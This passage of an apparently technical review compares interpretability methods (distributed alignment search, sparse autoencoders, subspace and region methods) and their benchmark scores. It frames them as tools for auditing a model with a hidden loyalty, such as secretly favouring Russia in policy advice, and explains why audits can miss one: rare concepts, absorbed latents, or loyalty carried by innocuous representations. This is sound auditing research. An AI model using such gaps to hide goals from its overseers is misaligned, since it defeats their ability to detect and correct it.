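Even if the investigator rules all of this out and the variable really is wrong, the score does not show which variable is right, because DAS compares the model only with the account it was given. In the NATO example, the 10 failures show that the answer can change when NATO does not. But questions about Russian gas exports, unlike questions about school funding, involve energy, trade, China and foreign policy as well as Russia. Each of these possible variables would need its own account and pairs, and the investigator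 would have to think of Russia or get the idea from another source, such as a dictionary of latents.

### When DAS finds a variable that is not there

DAS can also produce the expected outputs by making the model do something it never does on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it in a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number *x*, computes the activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is always *x*. The third entry carries *x* to the output, the first has no effect on it, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

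Let the base be *x* = 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the source be *x* = 5, with activation (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) instead combines the first two entries, which contribute nothing to the output for either input. The projections are about 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the source, so the edit adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0), or about (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), with an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so both directions are perfect if judged by outputs alone. The second swap works because the first entry differs between the inputs and the edit carries that difference into the second entry, which changes the output.

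Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2, using the order of the names as the variable. They searched inside an MLP, a part of the layer that expands the activation to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768. The compression discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so activations can differ in many ways without changing the MLP's output. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. For comparison, they searched the residual stream after the same layer. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, with the share of answers that changed to the wrong name in brackets. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

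| Part swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction learned by DAS | 47% (4%) | 141% (75%) |
| The same direction without the part that later computation ignores | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63%) |
| The whole activation | −8% (0%) | 124% (55%) |

The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in every row. Inside the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot reach the output by itself. Swapping the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require anything the MLP has learned. They recommend searching the residual stream, which earlier layers cannot bypass, and using more than a direction's effect on the output to check it.

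Wu and colleagues, who include the inventors of DAS, object to the word "illusion". They show that in the three-number network, even the direction (0, 0, 1), which picks out the entry that carries the information, seems to fail the test of removing the ignored part. The removal leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an edit with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 when it should reach 5. However, their calculation uses the shortened vector, while an interchange along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. After rescaling to that length, the output is 5 for both the good direction and the bad one, so the small network can't show whether the test is reliable. In GPT-2, the test does distinguish the good direction from the bad one.

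Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction inside the MLP changed only 4% of answers, so by the ordinary DAS score the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three with this much influence could change it. That matters to a researcher who is adding up partial effects, but much less to one who requires a high score. Makelov and colleagues also found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that often changed its answers about facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, such a direction need only return the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. Neither experiment produced an illusory direction that scored well on new pairs. The results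 are a good reason to use many pairs and to prefer the residual stream, but a weaker reason to distrust a high score obtained that way.

Sutter and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which concerns the kind of map a search may use. DAS rotates an activation before swapping part of it. The theory behind DAS does not require a rotation, and any invertible map would do. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any such map is allowed, one can match a network perfectly with any algorithm for the task. The proof rests on five assumptions:

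- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Because each input produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can in effect identify the input and rearrange the activations so that every swap gives the desired output. The investigator then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

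A proof that such a map exists does not mean that training will find it, but Sutter and colleagues often found one. They tested Pythia models on a version of the GPT-2 name task, using flexible maps built from small invertible networks. The maps scored 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Even after full training, only the two larger of the four models learn the task. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in a trained model. But in the object-comparing network, the flexible maps stayed near 50% for an account in which the network copies the first object, probably because the maps were still too small.

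Investigators who search only over rotations may miss variables that a model encodes nonlinearly, but allowing more flexible maps makes a high score weaker evidence. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Because DAS searches only over rotations, its results depend on an assumption about how models store information.

Rotations can also exploit chance structure, especially in large networks. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS scored no better than chance on small random networks, but that its score rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Wu and colleagues tried Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model with random weights. The best subspace scored 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It made the model more likely to answer "yes" or "no" but did not distinguish between them, and they could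 also find a subspace that did the same for "dog" and "give". When they changed the prompts, the score fell to 0%, whereas the subspace found in the trained Alpaca model had still worked after the same changes.

Boguraev and colleagues built a similar control into their grammar study. They kept the sentence openings but replaced the two verb forms with unrelated words, so that the model had to continue "The man beside the car" with "dog" and "The men beside the car" with "run". A direction that encodes singular versus plural should not affect that choice, but a direction that can force any word might. As a second control, they tested each direction on other grammatical constructions. The directions had significantly more effect on the same construction in other languages than on either control.

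## Listing candidates without labels

An investigator who can't name a variable can still divide the model's activations into parts and search them for one that matters. Each method relies on an assumption about how models store information and may miss a variable that doesn't fit it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) treat an activation as a sum of a few directions, neighbor distance minimization divides the activation space into independent subspaces, and mixtures of factor analyzers divide it into regions.

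### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *z* of latent strengths, most of which are 0. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of the activation:

*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *d*

The matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *c* and *d* are learned, and in the simplest version *f* replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, averaged over many activations, as

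‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ. Many newer SAEs leave out the second term and keep only the strongest latents, for example the top 64.

For example, ignoring offsets, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the activation (1, 2) with strengths 1 and 2, which sum to 3. A dictionary with the direction (0.45, 0.89) rebuilds it with one latent of strength 2.24. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the second has a lower loss because its total strength is lower. Over many activations, training therefore moves the dictionary toward directions along which activations often lie.

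The dictionaries are long. For example, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B activations, each a vector of 2,304 numbers, using 500 million tokens of web text. In most of their tests, between 80 and 320 latents were active at a time. Training doesn't label the latents, so a language model usually reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a description. Another model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

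A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that every activation is the sum of a few directions from a much longer list. This suits a concept that is either present or absent better than a variable with many values. For example, the variable "country" might be split into separate latents for France, Japan and so on, with nothing in the SAE to connect them.

### Neighbor distance minimization

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for whole variables instead. They argue that a model can store all the values of one variable in overlapping directions within a small subspace, because the variable takes only one value at a time (if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob). Values of different variables do occur together, so they would interfere unless the model kept them in perpendicular subspaces. Huang and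 Hahn found this arrangement in tiny networks they trained on data with this structure.

Their method, neighbor distance minimization, rotates the activation space as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, then cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. For every activation and every block, it finds the other activation that is closest when judged by that block alone. Training adjusts the rotation *R* to make these distances small:

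minimize (1/*N*) Σₛ Σₙ distance(*hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾, nearest other *h*⁽ˢ⁾)

where *N* is the number of activations and *hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the rotated activation *n* that lies in block *s*.

A small example shows why this separates variables. Two yes-or-no variables produce four activations: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If each coordinate is its own block, every activation has a neighbor with the same first number and a neighbor with the same second number, so all the distances are 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each new coordinate a mix of the two variables. The first coordinate becomes 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, and the second becomes 0, −0.71, 0.71 and 0. Half of the distances are then 0.71, and the quantity that training minimizes rises from 0 to 0.71.

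Huang and Hahn also explain the objective in terms of information. Roughly, closer neighbors mean a block has lower entropy, a measure of how much it varies. Rotating the space doesn't change the entropy of the whole, so lowering the entropies of the separate blocks lowers the information they share. The method therefore looks for blocks that are as independent as possible.

The method sets the block sizes by merging. It starts with equal blocks of at least 32 coordinates and, at intervals during training, estimates the mutual information between each pair, which is how much can be learned about one block from the other. It divides this by the pair's combined size, merges pairs that exceed a threshold, and stops when no pair does. An activation in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, so the list can have at most 24 subspaces, few enough for a person to examine every one.

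Huang and Hahn interpreted subspaces by collecting texts with similar activations in each one. For one occurrence of the word "a", one subspace encoded the current word, another the previous word ("under"), another the position in the text, and another the topic (licenses and permission). These roles were mostly the same for other texts, though some subspaces changed roles when a particular mechanism was active, and some small subspaces had no clear meaning.

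### The test on known GPT-2 circuits

Huang and Hahn then tested whether the subspaces match variables that earlier research had found in GPT-2 Small. In four of their five tests, the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. In the fifth, it completes a range of years with a later year. For each test, they chose one piece of information, such as which name appears twice, and took activations from inputs where that information was different. They swapped these activations into one subspace at a time and measured how much each swap changed the output.

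If one subspace holds the variable, swapping that subspace should produce nearly all of the effect. Huang and Hahn measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has all of it. They computed it for the raw effects, for the effects divided by each subspace's size, and for the effects divided by each subspace's variance. The table gives the average of the three. Judging from examples, they considered anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

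| Information changed | Neighbor distance minimization | Clusters of SAE latents | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| The repeated name itself, layer 8 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Last two digits of the starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
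| Average | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

These are good results for a method that never sees the task's answers, but Huang and Hahn report the settings that did best on these same tests. An auditor looking for an unknown variable has no such tests for tuning and should expect somewhat worse results. The method's advantage over clusters of SAE latents is also uneven. On raw effects alone, the clusters did better for the repeated name (0.74 against 0.50) and for its position in layer 8 (0.73 against 0.63).

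A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests that the method can work on larger models. The prompt stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then repeated the sentence for the model to complete. The model answered "Literature" about 60% of the time and otherwise gave the correct answer, "Physics". Huang and Hahn then replaced the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about a made-up person. After this change, the model always answered "Literature", as if its stored facts about Planck were no longer available. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, mattered for copying the answer from the prompt. Nobody has worked out the full mechanism in this model, so it's harder to say what the subspaces represent.

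Because the blocks start at 32 dimensions, a variable with only a few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, would probably share a block with other information. The subspaces must also be perpendicular, but the model's own variables may not be. Even in the tiny networks, training sometimes got stuck with two variables still mixed.

For the model secretly loyal to Russia, a list like this might contain a subspace for the country under discussion. That would help, but Russia would be one value among many, and the auditor would still have to find out which value changes the model's advice.

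### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from evidence that activations gather in clusters of related text, and that within a cluster they vary in only a few ways. Their method describes an activation *x* in region *k* as

*x* = *μₖ* + *Wₖz* + noise

Here *μₖ* is the region's center, the columns of *Wₖ* are directions that apply only in that region, and *z* is the activation's position along those directions. One can picture each region as a cloud of points stretched along its own directions. Shafran and colleagues used 10 directions per region and between 1,000 and 32,000 regions.

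Ordinary clustering provides the starting centers. Training then adjusts the centers, directions, noise and region sizes to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a batch of *B* activations, it minimizes

−(1/*B*) Σᵢ log Σₖ *πₖ* *p*(*xᵢ* | region *k*)

where *πₖ* is the share of activations that belong to region *k*. The same probabilities then show which region best explains a new activation. Shafran and colleagues trained on 100 million activations from each of several layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

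One region covers genres. Moving an activation toward the region's center makes words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Within the region, one direction promotes fantasy and adventure, a second promotes television, and a third promotes detective and spy stories. A much narrower region covers the word "National", and its directions separate historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. Broad concepts often span several regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors, and 20% shared a theme with all three.

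These descriptions seem easy to read. Weighted by size, judges could interpret 96% of an average reconstruction in context, compared with 29% for SAEs. But this gap exaggerates the difference because the judges had different tasks. With the new method, they assessed only two parts of each activation, its region and its position there, and for the position they saw similar and dissimilar texts side by side. For SAEs, they had to match existing short descriptions to the text for every active latent. Still, masks built from the regions also located named variables better than masks built from SAE latents.

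A tendency that spans many topics could be hard to see in such a list. If a model favors Russia when it discusses energy, defense and trade, that preference might be a small shift in each of several regions, and no region would be about Russia's interests.

| Method | What training minimizes | What a candidate is | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Reconstruction error plus the sum of latent strengths | A single direction | Each activation is a sum of a few directions |
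| Neighbor distance minimization | Distance to the nearest neighbor in each subspace | A subspace of 32 or more dimensions | Variables occupy independent, perpendicular subspaces |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | The improbability of the observed activations | A region with a center and its own subspace | Activations form clusters that vary in a few ways |

### Why many lists fit equally well

None of these objectives refers to the model's variables, so a list can score well without matching them. A region's directions in a mixture of factor analyzers are a clear example. The probabilities depend on the directions only through the product *WWᵀ*. If *Q* is any rotation, replacing *W* with *WQ* gives

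(*WQ*)(*WQ*)ᵀ = *WQQᵀWᵀ* = *WWᵀ*

Every rotated set of directions fits the activations exactly as well as the original, so Shafran and colleagues treat the region's subspace, rather than its individual directions, as meaningful.

Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If several independent factors generate some data, infinitely many ways of mixing all the factors together would produce exactly the same data. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the original factors from these mixtures, so a method has to make further assumptions to choose between them.

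Sparsity is one such assumption, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that it can be enough. Suppose every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed dictionary, the directions are distinct enough that their strengths can be recovered, and every combination of *K* directions occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer entries would sometimes need at least 2*K* directions for one activation.

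They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To mention a tree elsewhere, this person would have to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. This argument requires that some trees appear without sidewalks. If two concepts always occur together in the text, as truth and expert opinion may, sparsity doesn't separate them.

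The theorem also doesn't show that real activations meet its conditions, or that training finds the best dictionary when they do.

### Different runs, different latents

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights before training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting SAEs. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a small Pythia model, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even across nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other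 eight.

Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. An investigator who had trained only the other SAE would have missed it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to find out which latents recur across runs. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but GPT-2 is small, the SAEs had only about 16,000 latents, and a match required only similar decoder directions. Most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

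Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some of the stable latents from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Removing the stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to refer to spelling, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents.

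Together, however, the unstable latents covered much the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. Each run divided that subspace differently, and one would expect this if many sets of directions describe it about equally well. An investigator who can't find a particular latent again should therefore check whether the subspace around it reappears.

Several methods now make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many runs, removed duplicates and built new SAEs from the most stable ones. The new SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. But stability would be a poor filter for an audit, because unstable latents are active less often on average and a hidden behavior may be rare. An auditor has more reason to keep the latents from all the runs, even though the list is longer.

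*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) trains a dictionary without an encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates all the latent strengths in a single step, often poorly. The new method instead solves a small optimization problem for each activation to find the best strengths, then uses these to update the directions. In two language models and two vision models, the directions were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six kinds of SAE, and the strengths were 35.9% more consistent. On synthetic data, where the true directions are known, more consistent methods also tended to recover more of them. However, the synthetic data really were sums of a few directions. If a model's activations don't have this structure, different runs could agree on the same wrong dictionary.

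### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also contain a concept in a form that an investigator doesn't recognize. In splitting, a larger SAE replaces a general latent with several specific ones. In absorption, a general latent stays in the dictionary but doesn't activate in some cases where it should, because a more specific latent activates instead. In an example from Paulo and Belrose, a latent for words that start with "L" can fail to activate on "lion" when "lion" has its own latent.

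The sparsity term in the loss helps explain this. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with L" and (0, 1) the direction for everything else about lions, and suppose the activation for "lion" is (1, 1). Two latents, one for each direction, would reconstruct it with strengths 1 and 1, which sum to 2. A single "lion" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of only 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the "lion" latent includes the first letter and the general "starts with L" latent stays at 0.

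The same thing could mislead an auditor. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for Russia and another for Russian gas, and the second has absorbed the first. The auditor removes the Russia latent and sees no change in the model's answers about gas exports, because the information about Russia is in the Russian gas latent. The auditor then wrongly concludes that Russia has nothing to do with those answers.

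Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, try to undo absorption during training. Their method looks for the general latents, or parents, that a specific latent depends on. A latent can have more than one parent, so a latent for Russian gas could have both Russia and gas as parents. The method then splits the specific latent's direction into a part that lines up with its parents and a remainder, and moves the first part back to the parents. This substantially reduced absorption, and adding or removing the resulting latents affected the model more than adding or removing ordinary ones.

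Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that splitting may be temporary. Their theory predicts that larger SAEs keep the most common concepts and add rarer ones, so a general concept that disappears at one size should return at a larger one. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had matches at every larger size. For three hierarchies, including one of places and one of species, the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes, and some general concepts did disappear and return. This is good evidence against the view that SAEs only become more fragmented as they grow. But the experiments did not include activations from inside a model that generates text, and the theory requires a suitable choice of sparsity.

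### Rare concepts

A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about ten times in a billion tokens, about five times in the 500 million that Korznikov and colleagues used, and about once in the 100 million activations used to fit each mixture of factor analyzers. Even ten examples are very few to learn a direction from. Learning the concept would also barely lower the loss, which is averaged over all tokens. Other things being equal, a latent for a concept a thousand times more common would lower the loss about a thousand times as much.

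Korznikov and colleagues tested how a direction's frequency affects whether SAEs recover it, using synthetic activations built from 3,200 known directions. Some directions were active in one activation out of 16, and others in only one out of about 300,000. Four kinds of SAE all explained about 71% of the variation, which would normally be considered a decent reconstruction. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Even the rarest direction in the test was about 300 times more common than a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens.

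Choi and colleagues found that recovery by ordinary SAEs was high with small dictionaries and fairly even frequencies, but fell sharply as dictionaries grew and frequencies became more unequal. Their own method recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. However, they trained on one million synthetic activations, so the test could not include anything as rare as one in 100 million.

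According to the theory from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, whether an SAE learns a concept depends on how common the concept is in its training text. SAEs that they trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, and under the theory the shared latents come from concepts common in both collections. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model's policy advice could therefore train an SAE on policy discussions, where a concept that is very rare on the web might be common. The auditor would have to guess the right area, but not the variable itself.

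### Whether trained dictionaries beat random ones

A long enough list will contain entries that look meaningful by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but the latents received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. This may be because the activations still reflect the input text. A latent with a clear description can therefore reveal a pattern in the text without revealing anything the model has learned to compute.

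Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged but restricted the SAE's training. One baseline fixed the latents' directions at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. Another let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or higher. Across the standard evaluations, the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts about cities.

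These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they may seem, because the second baseline can still learn a good deal. If a useful direction *t* is perpendicular to a random starting direction *r*, the baseline can still reach 0.8*r* + 0.6*t*, which is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to *t*. When the directions were fixed, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs at similar settings. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

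Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a fully random SAE, adjusting only its threshold so that the usual number of latents were active. It scored below a trained SAE on all six benchmarks. The table shows results for three of these benchmarks and includes a version of the trained SAE in which Chanin shuffled the directions among the latents.

| SAE | Detecting concepts | Interpretability | Editing one fact without others |
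|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Trained, directions shuffled | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Training clearly matters, but the random SAE scores high enough that someone could mistake it for a weak but working one. The shuffled SAE is more instructive for localization. Its latents are active on exactly the same text as before, so the first two scores don't change, even though every latent now has the wrong direction. A good description of a latent is therefore no evidence that its direction affects the output.

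*SAE-Audit* (2026) used an SAE to find properties of clinical trials and checked them against a collection in which annotators had marked 167 attributes of the eligibility rules. It reports that the SAE's latents matched these attributes better than random directions did, by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in predicting whether a trial would be completed, the SAE was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than a random dictionary, a difference that could be due to chance.

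Comparisons that use interventions can mislead when the interventions are made at different tokens. Researchers often switch a latent off at the token where it is most active and measure how much the output changes. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs from the same starting values with small differences in training. For a given latent, two of these SAEs had the same most active token only 14% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement about a latent's importance came from measuring it at different tokens, and the disagreement nearly vanished when Noël used the same tokens for all six. A comparison between a trained dictionary and a random one also needs to use the same tokens for both.

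### When no latent looks suspicious

Suppose an auditor finds no sign of a hidden loyalty in a dictionary. How much this should reassure the auditor depends on how likely the dictionary was to reveal a loyalty if the model had one. Assume the auditor initially put the chance of a loyalty at 10%, and that a model without one never produces a suspicious latent. If the dictionary would reveal a real loyalty half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. In the synthetic test with unequal frequencies, most SAEs recovered only about 8% of the directions. If the dictionary would reveal a real loyalty at that rate, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%.

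Training more dictionaries helps if the latent is unstable, meaning that it appears in only some runs. A latent that appears in 5% of runs has about a 40% chance of appearing in at least one of ten. If the concept is too rare in the training text, every run will miss it, so more dictionaries won't help. An auditor can estimate the chance of success by training a copy of the model to have a known loyalty, ideally one that comes up about as often as the suspected one, and checking whether the same procedure finds it. If it reliably does, finding nothing in the original model is evidence against the suspected loyalty.

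No improvement to the dictionary would help if the model has no separate latent for its loyalty. The loyalty could instead lie in how later layers use an ordinary representation of Russia when the model gives policy advice. The latent for Russia would then be on the list with an accurate, innocuous description, and the auditor would have no reason to investigate it.

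## How much accuracy is lost without labels

Researchers usually compare supervised and unsupervised methods on variables they already know, such as the continent of a city. In the fullest comparison so far, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored 6 to 27 percentage points below distributed alignment search (DAS). Factor analyzers, the best unsupervised method overall, ranged from slightly above DAS to 21 points below it. An auditor without labels would probably lose more accuracy, because these tests used labels to choose among the candidates that the unsupervised methods produced.

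### The benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared set of tasks, models and counterfactual pairs. Its tasks include multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition, and questions about a city's continent, country or language.

Pairing a base question with a source question separates variables that are otherwise easy to confuse. In one multiple-choice base question, the correct answer is "brown", the fourth option, with the letter D. If the correct option in the source question is second, with the letter Q, a method that transfers only its position should make the model reply "B", the letter of the second option in the base question. A method that transfers the answer letter should make the model reply "Q".

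For cities, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute being swapped, and half ask about an attribute that should stay the same. A swap with no effect would therefore score about 50%, or somewhat more when the two cities often share the swapped attribute. The score of 56% for country is close to that baseline.

DAS learns its own directions from these pairs. An SAE already has its directions, so someone has to decide which latents to swap. Mueller and colleagues made this choice with a mask, which gives each latent a weight *m* between 0 and 1:

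edited strength = (1 − *m*) × base strength + *m* × source strength

Training uses gradient descent to adjust the weights so that the expected output becomes more likely, and pushes them toward 0 or 1. The same procedure can select neurons, or directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most.

Mueller and colleagues tried every layer and a few token positions. Averaged over layers, DAS did best on every variable but one. In the best layer, masks over SAE latents never beat masks over neurons by more than one point, and they often did much worse. This is a poor result for SAEs, since neurons come with the model and need no training. On school science questions, for example, the best-layer scores for the position of the answer were:

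| What the swap replaces | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 88% | 84% |
| Neurons chosen by a mask | 80% | 82% |
| SAE latents chosen by a mask | 70% | 67% |
| The whole activation | 74% | 72% |

Swapping carefully chosen latents did worse than swapping everything. One likely reason is that an SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, and the benchmark leaves the base's reconstruction error in place during each swap. If part of the variable lies in that error, swapping latents cannot transfer it.

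Labels add almost no accuracy when a variable is very easy to change. Swapping the whole activation changes the letter of the answer 100% of the time in the best layer, because by the last layer the final token's activation holds little more than the model's next word. On the same variable, neuron masks score 99% to 100%, and SAE masks score 94% on Llama-3.1.

The gap also shrinks when every method fails. In two-digit addition, the proposed variable was whether the units digits produce a carry. No method scored above 44% on Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. On Llama-3.1, DAS reached 65% and SAE masks 55%, but even the 65% is doubtful evidence that DAS found the carry. In half of the pairs, changing the carry always changed the tens digit of the answer, so a subspace for that digit would have scored just as well. On the other half, which used random pairs of sums, DAS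 failed. The models may not compute a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that no subspace captures.

### Adding nonlinear steps to DAS

The benchmark is open to new methods, and entries in a 2025 competition based on it raised the supervised scores further. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes two extensions of DAS from one team. One passes the activation through a small neural network during training, while the other only applies a smooth function that maps each number to between −1 and 1.

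For cities in Llama-3.1, the simpler extension raised the best-layer score from 83% to 89% for continent, from 64% to 79% for country, and from 70% to 79% for language. On addition, the score stayed at 65%. SAE masks score 57% for country, so their gap to the best supervised method on that variable grew from 7 points to 22.

Some of this gain may be an artifact, like the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues got with flexible maps on untrained models. The small network did no better on cities than the simpler function, so the improvement probably doesn't depend on the network's extra flexibility. Still, the organizers want more controls before concluding that the variables are in the model.

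### Where factor analyzers close the gap

Shafran and colleagues added mixtures of factor analyzers, which describe activations by region, to the same benchmark. The table shows their results for Gemma-2, using each method's best layer. They took the other four methods' scores from the benchmark, but these scores differ from its published figures by up to about three points.

| Variable | PCA + mask | SAE + mask | Factor analyzers + mask | Neurons + mask | DAS |
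|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of the answer (multiple choice) | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |

The factor analyzers matched DAS on continent but trailed it by 6 points on language and 8 on country. On Llama-3.1, they came within 2 points of DAS on all three city attributes.

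On multiple choice, however, DAS led the factor analyzers by 12 points on Gemma-2 and by 21 on Llama-3.1 (91.7% against 70.5%). On Llama-3.1 the factor analyzers also scored below both PCA and plain neurons. The position of an answer is more abstract than the continent of a city and has less to do with the topic of the text, which might explain why a method based on clusters of similar activations locates it less accurately.

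An experiment by Shafran and colleagues fits this explanation. They restricted the mask to the centers of the regions, so a swap could change an activation's region but not its position within the region. The city scores hardly changed, but the multiple-choice score on Gemma-2 fell from 80% to 39%. When they instead replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer for all the activations, the city scores were just as good, but the multiple-choice score was only 35%. So the multiple-choice task needs both the regions and the directions inside them, while simpler descriptions are enough for cities.

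The success on cities is also somewhat puzzling, because a single factor analyzer is closely related to PCA, differing mainly in how it treats noise, yet it scored about 16 points higher on continent. Tuning could explain part of the difference. Shafran and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best on the validation data, whereas Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for good settings for their baselines. On Gemma-2, the factor analyzers also scored highest for continent near the end of the model, while SAE and neuron masks peaked around two-thirds of the way through. At such a late layer, a swap might be transferring the answer the model is about to give rather than a stored fact about the city.

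### How much labeling the unsupervised scores include

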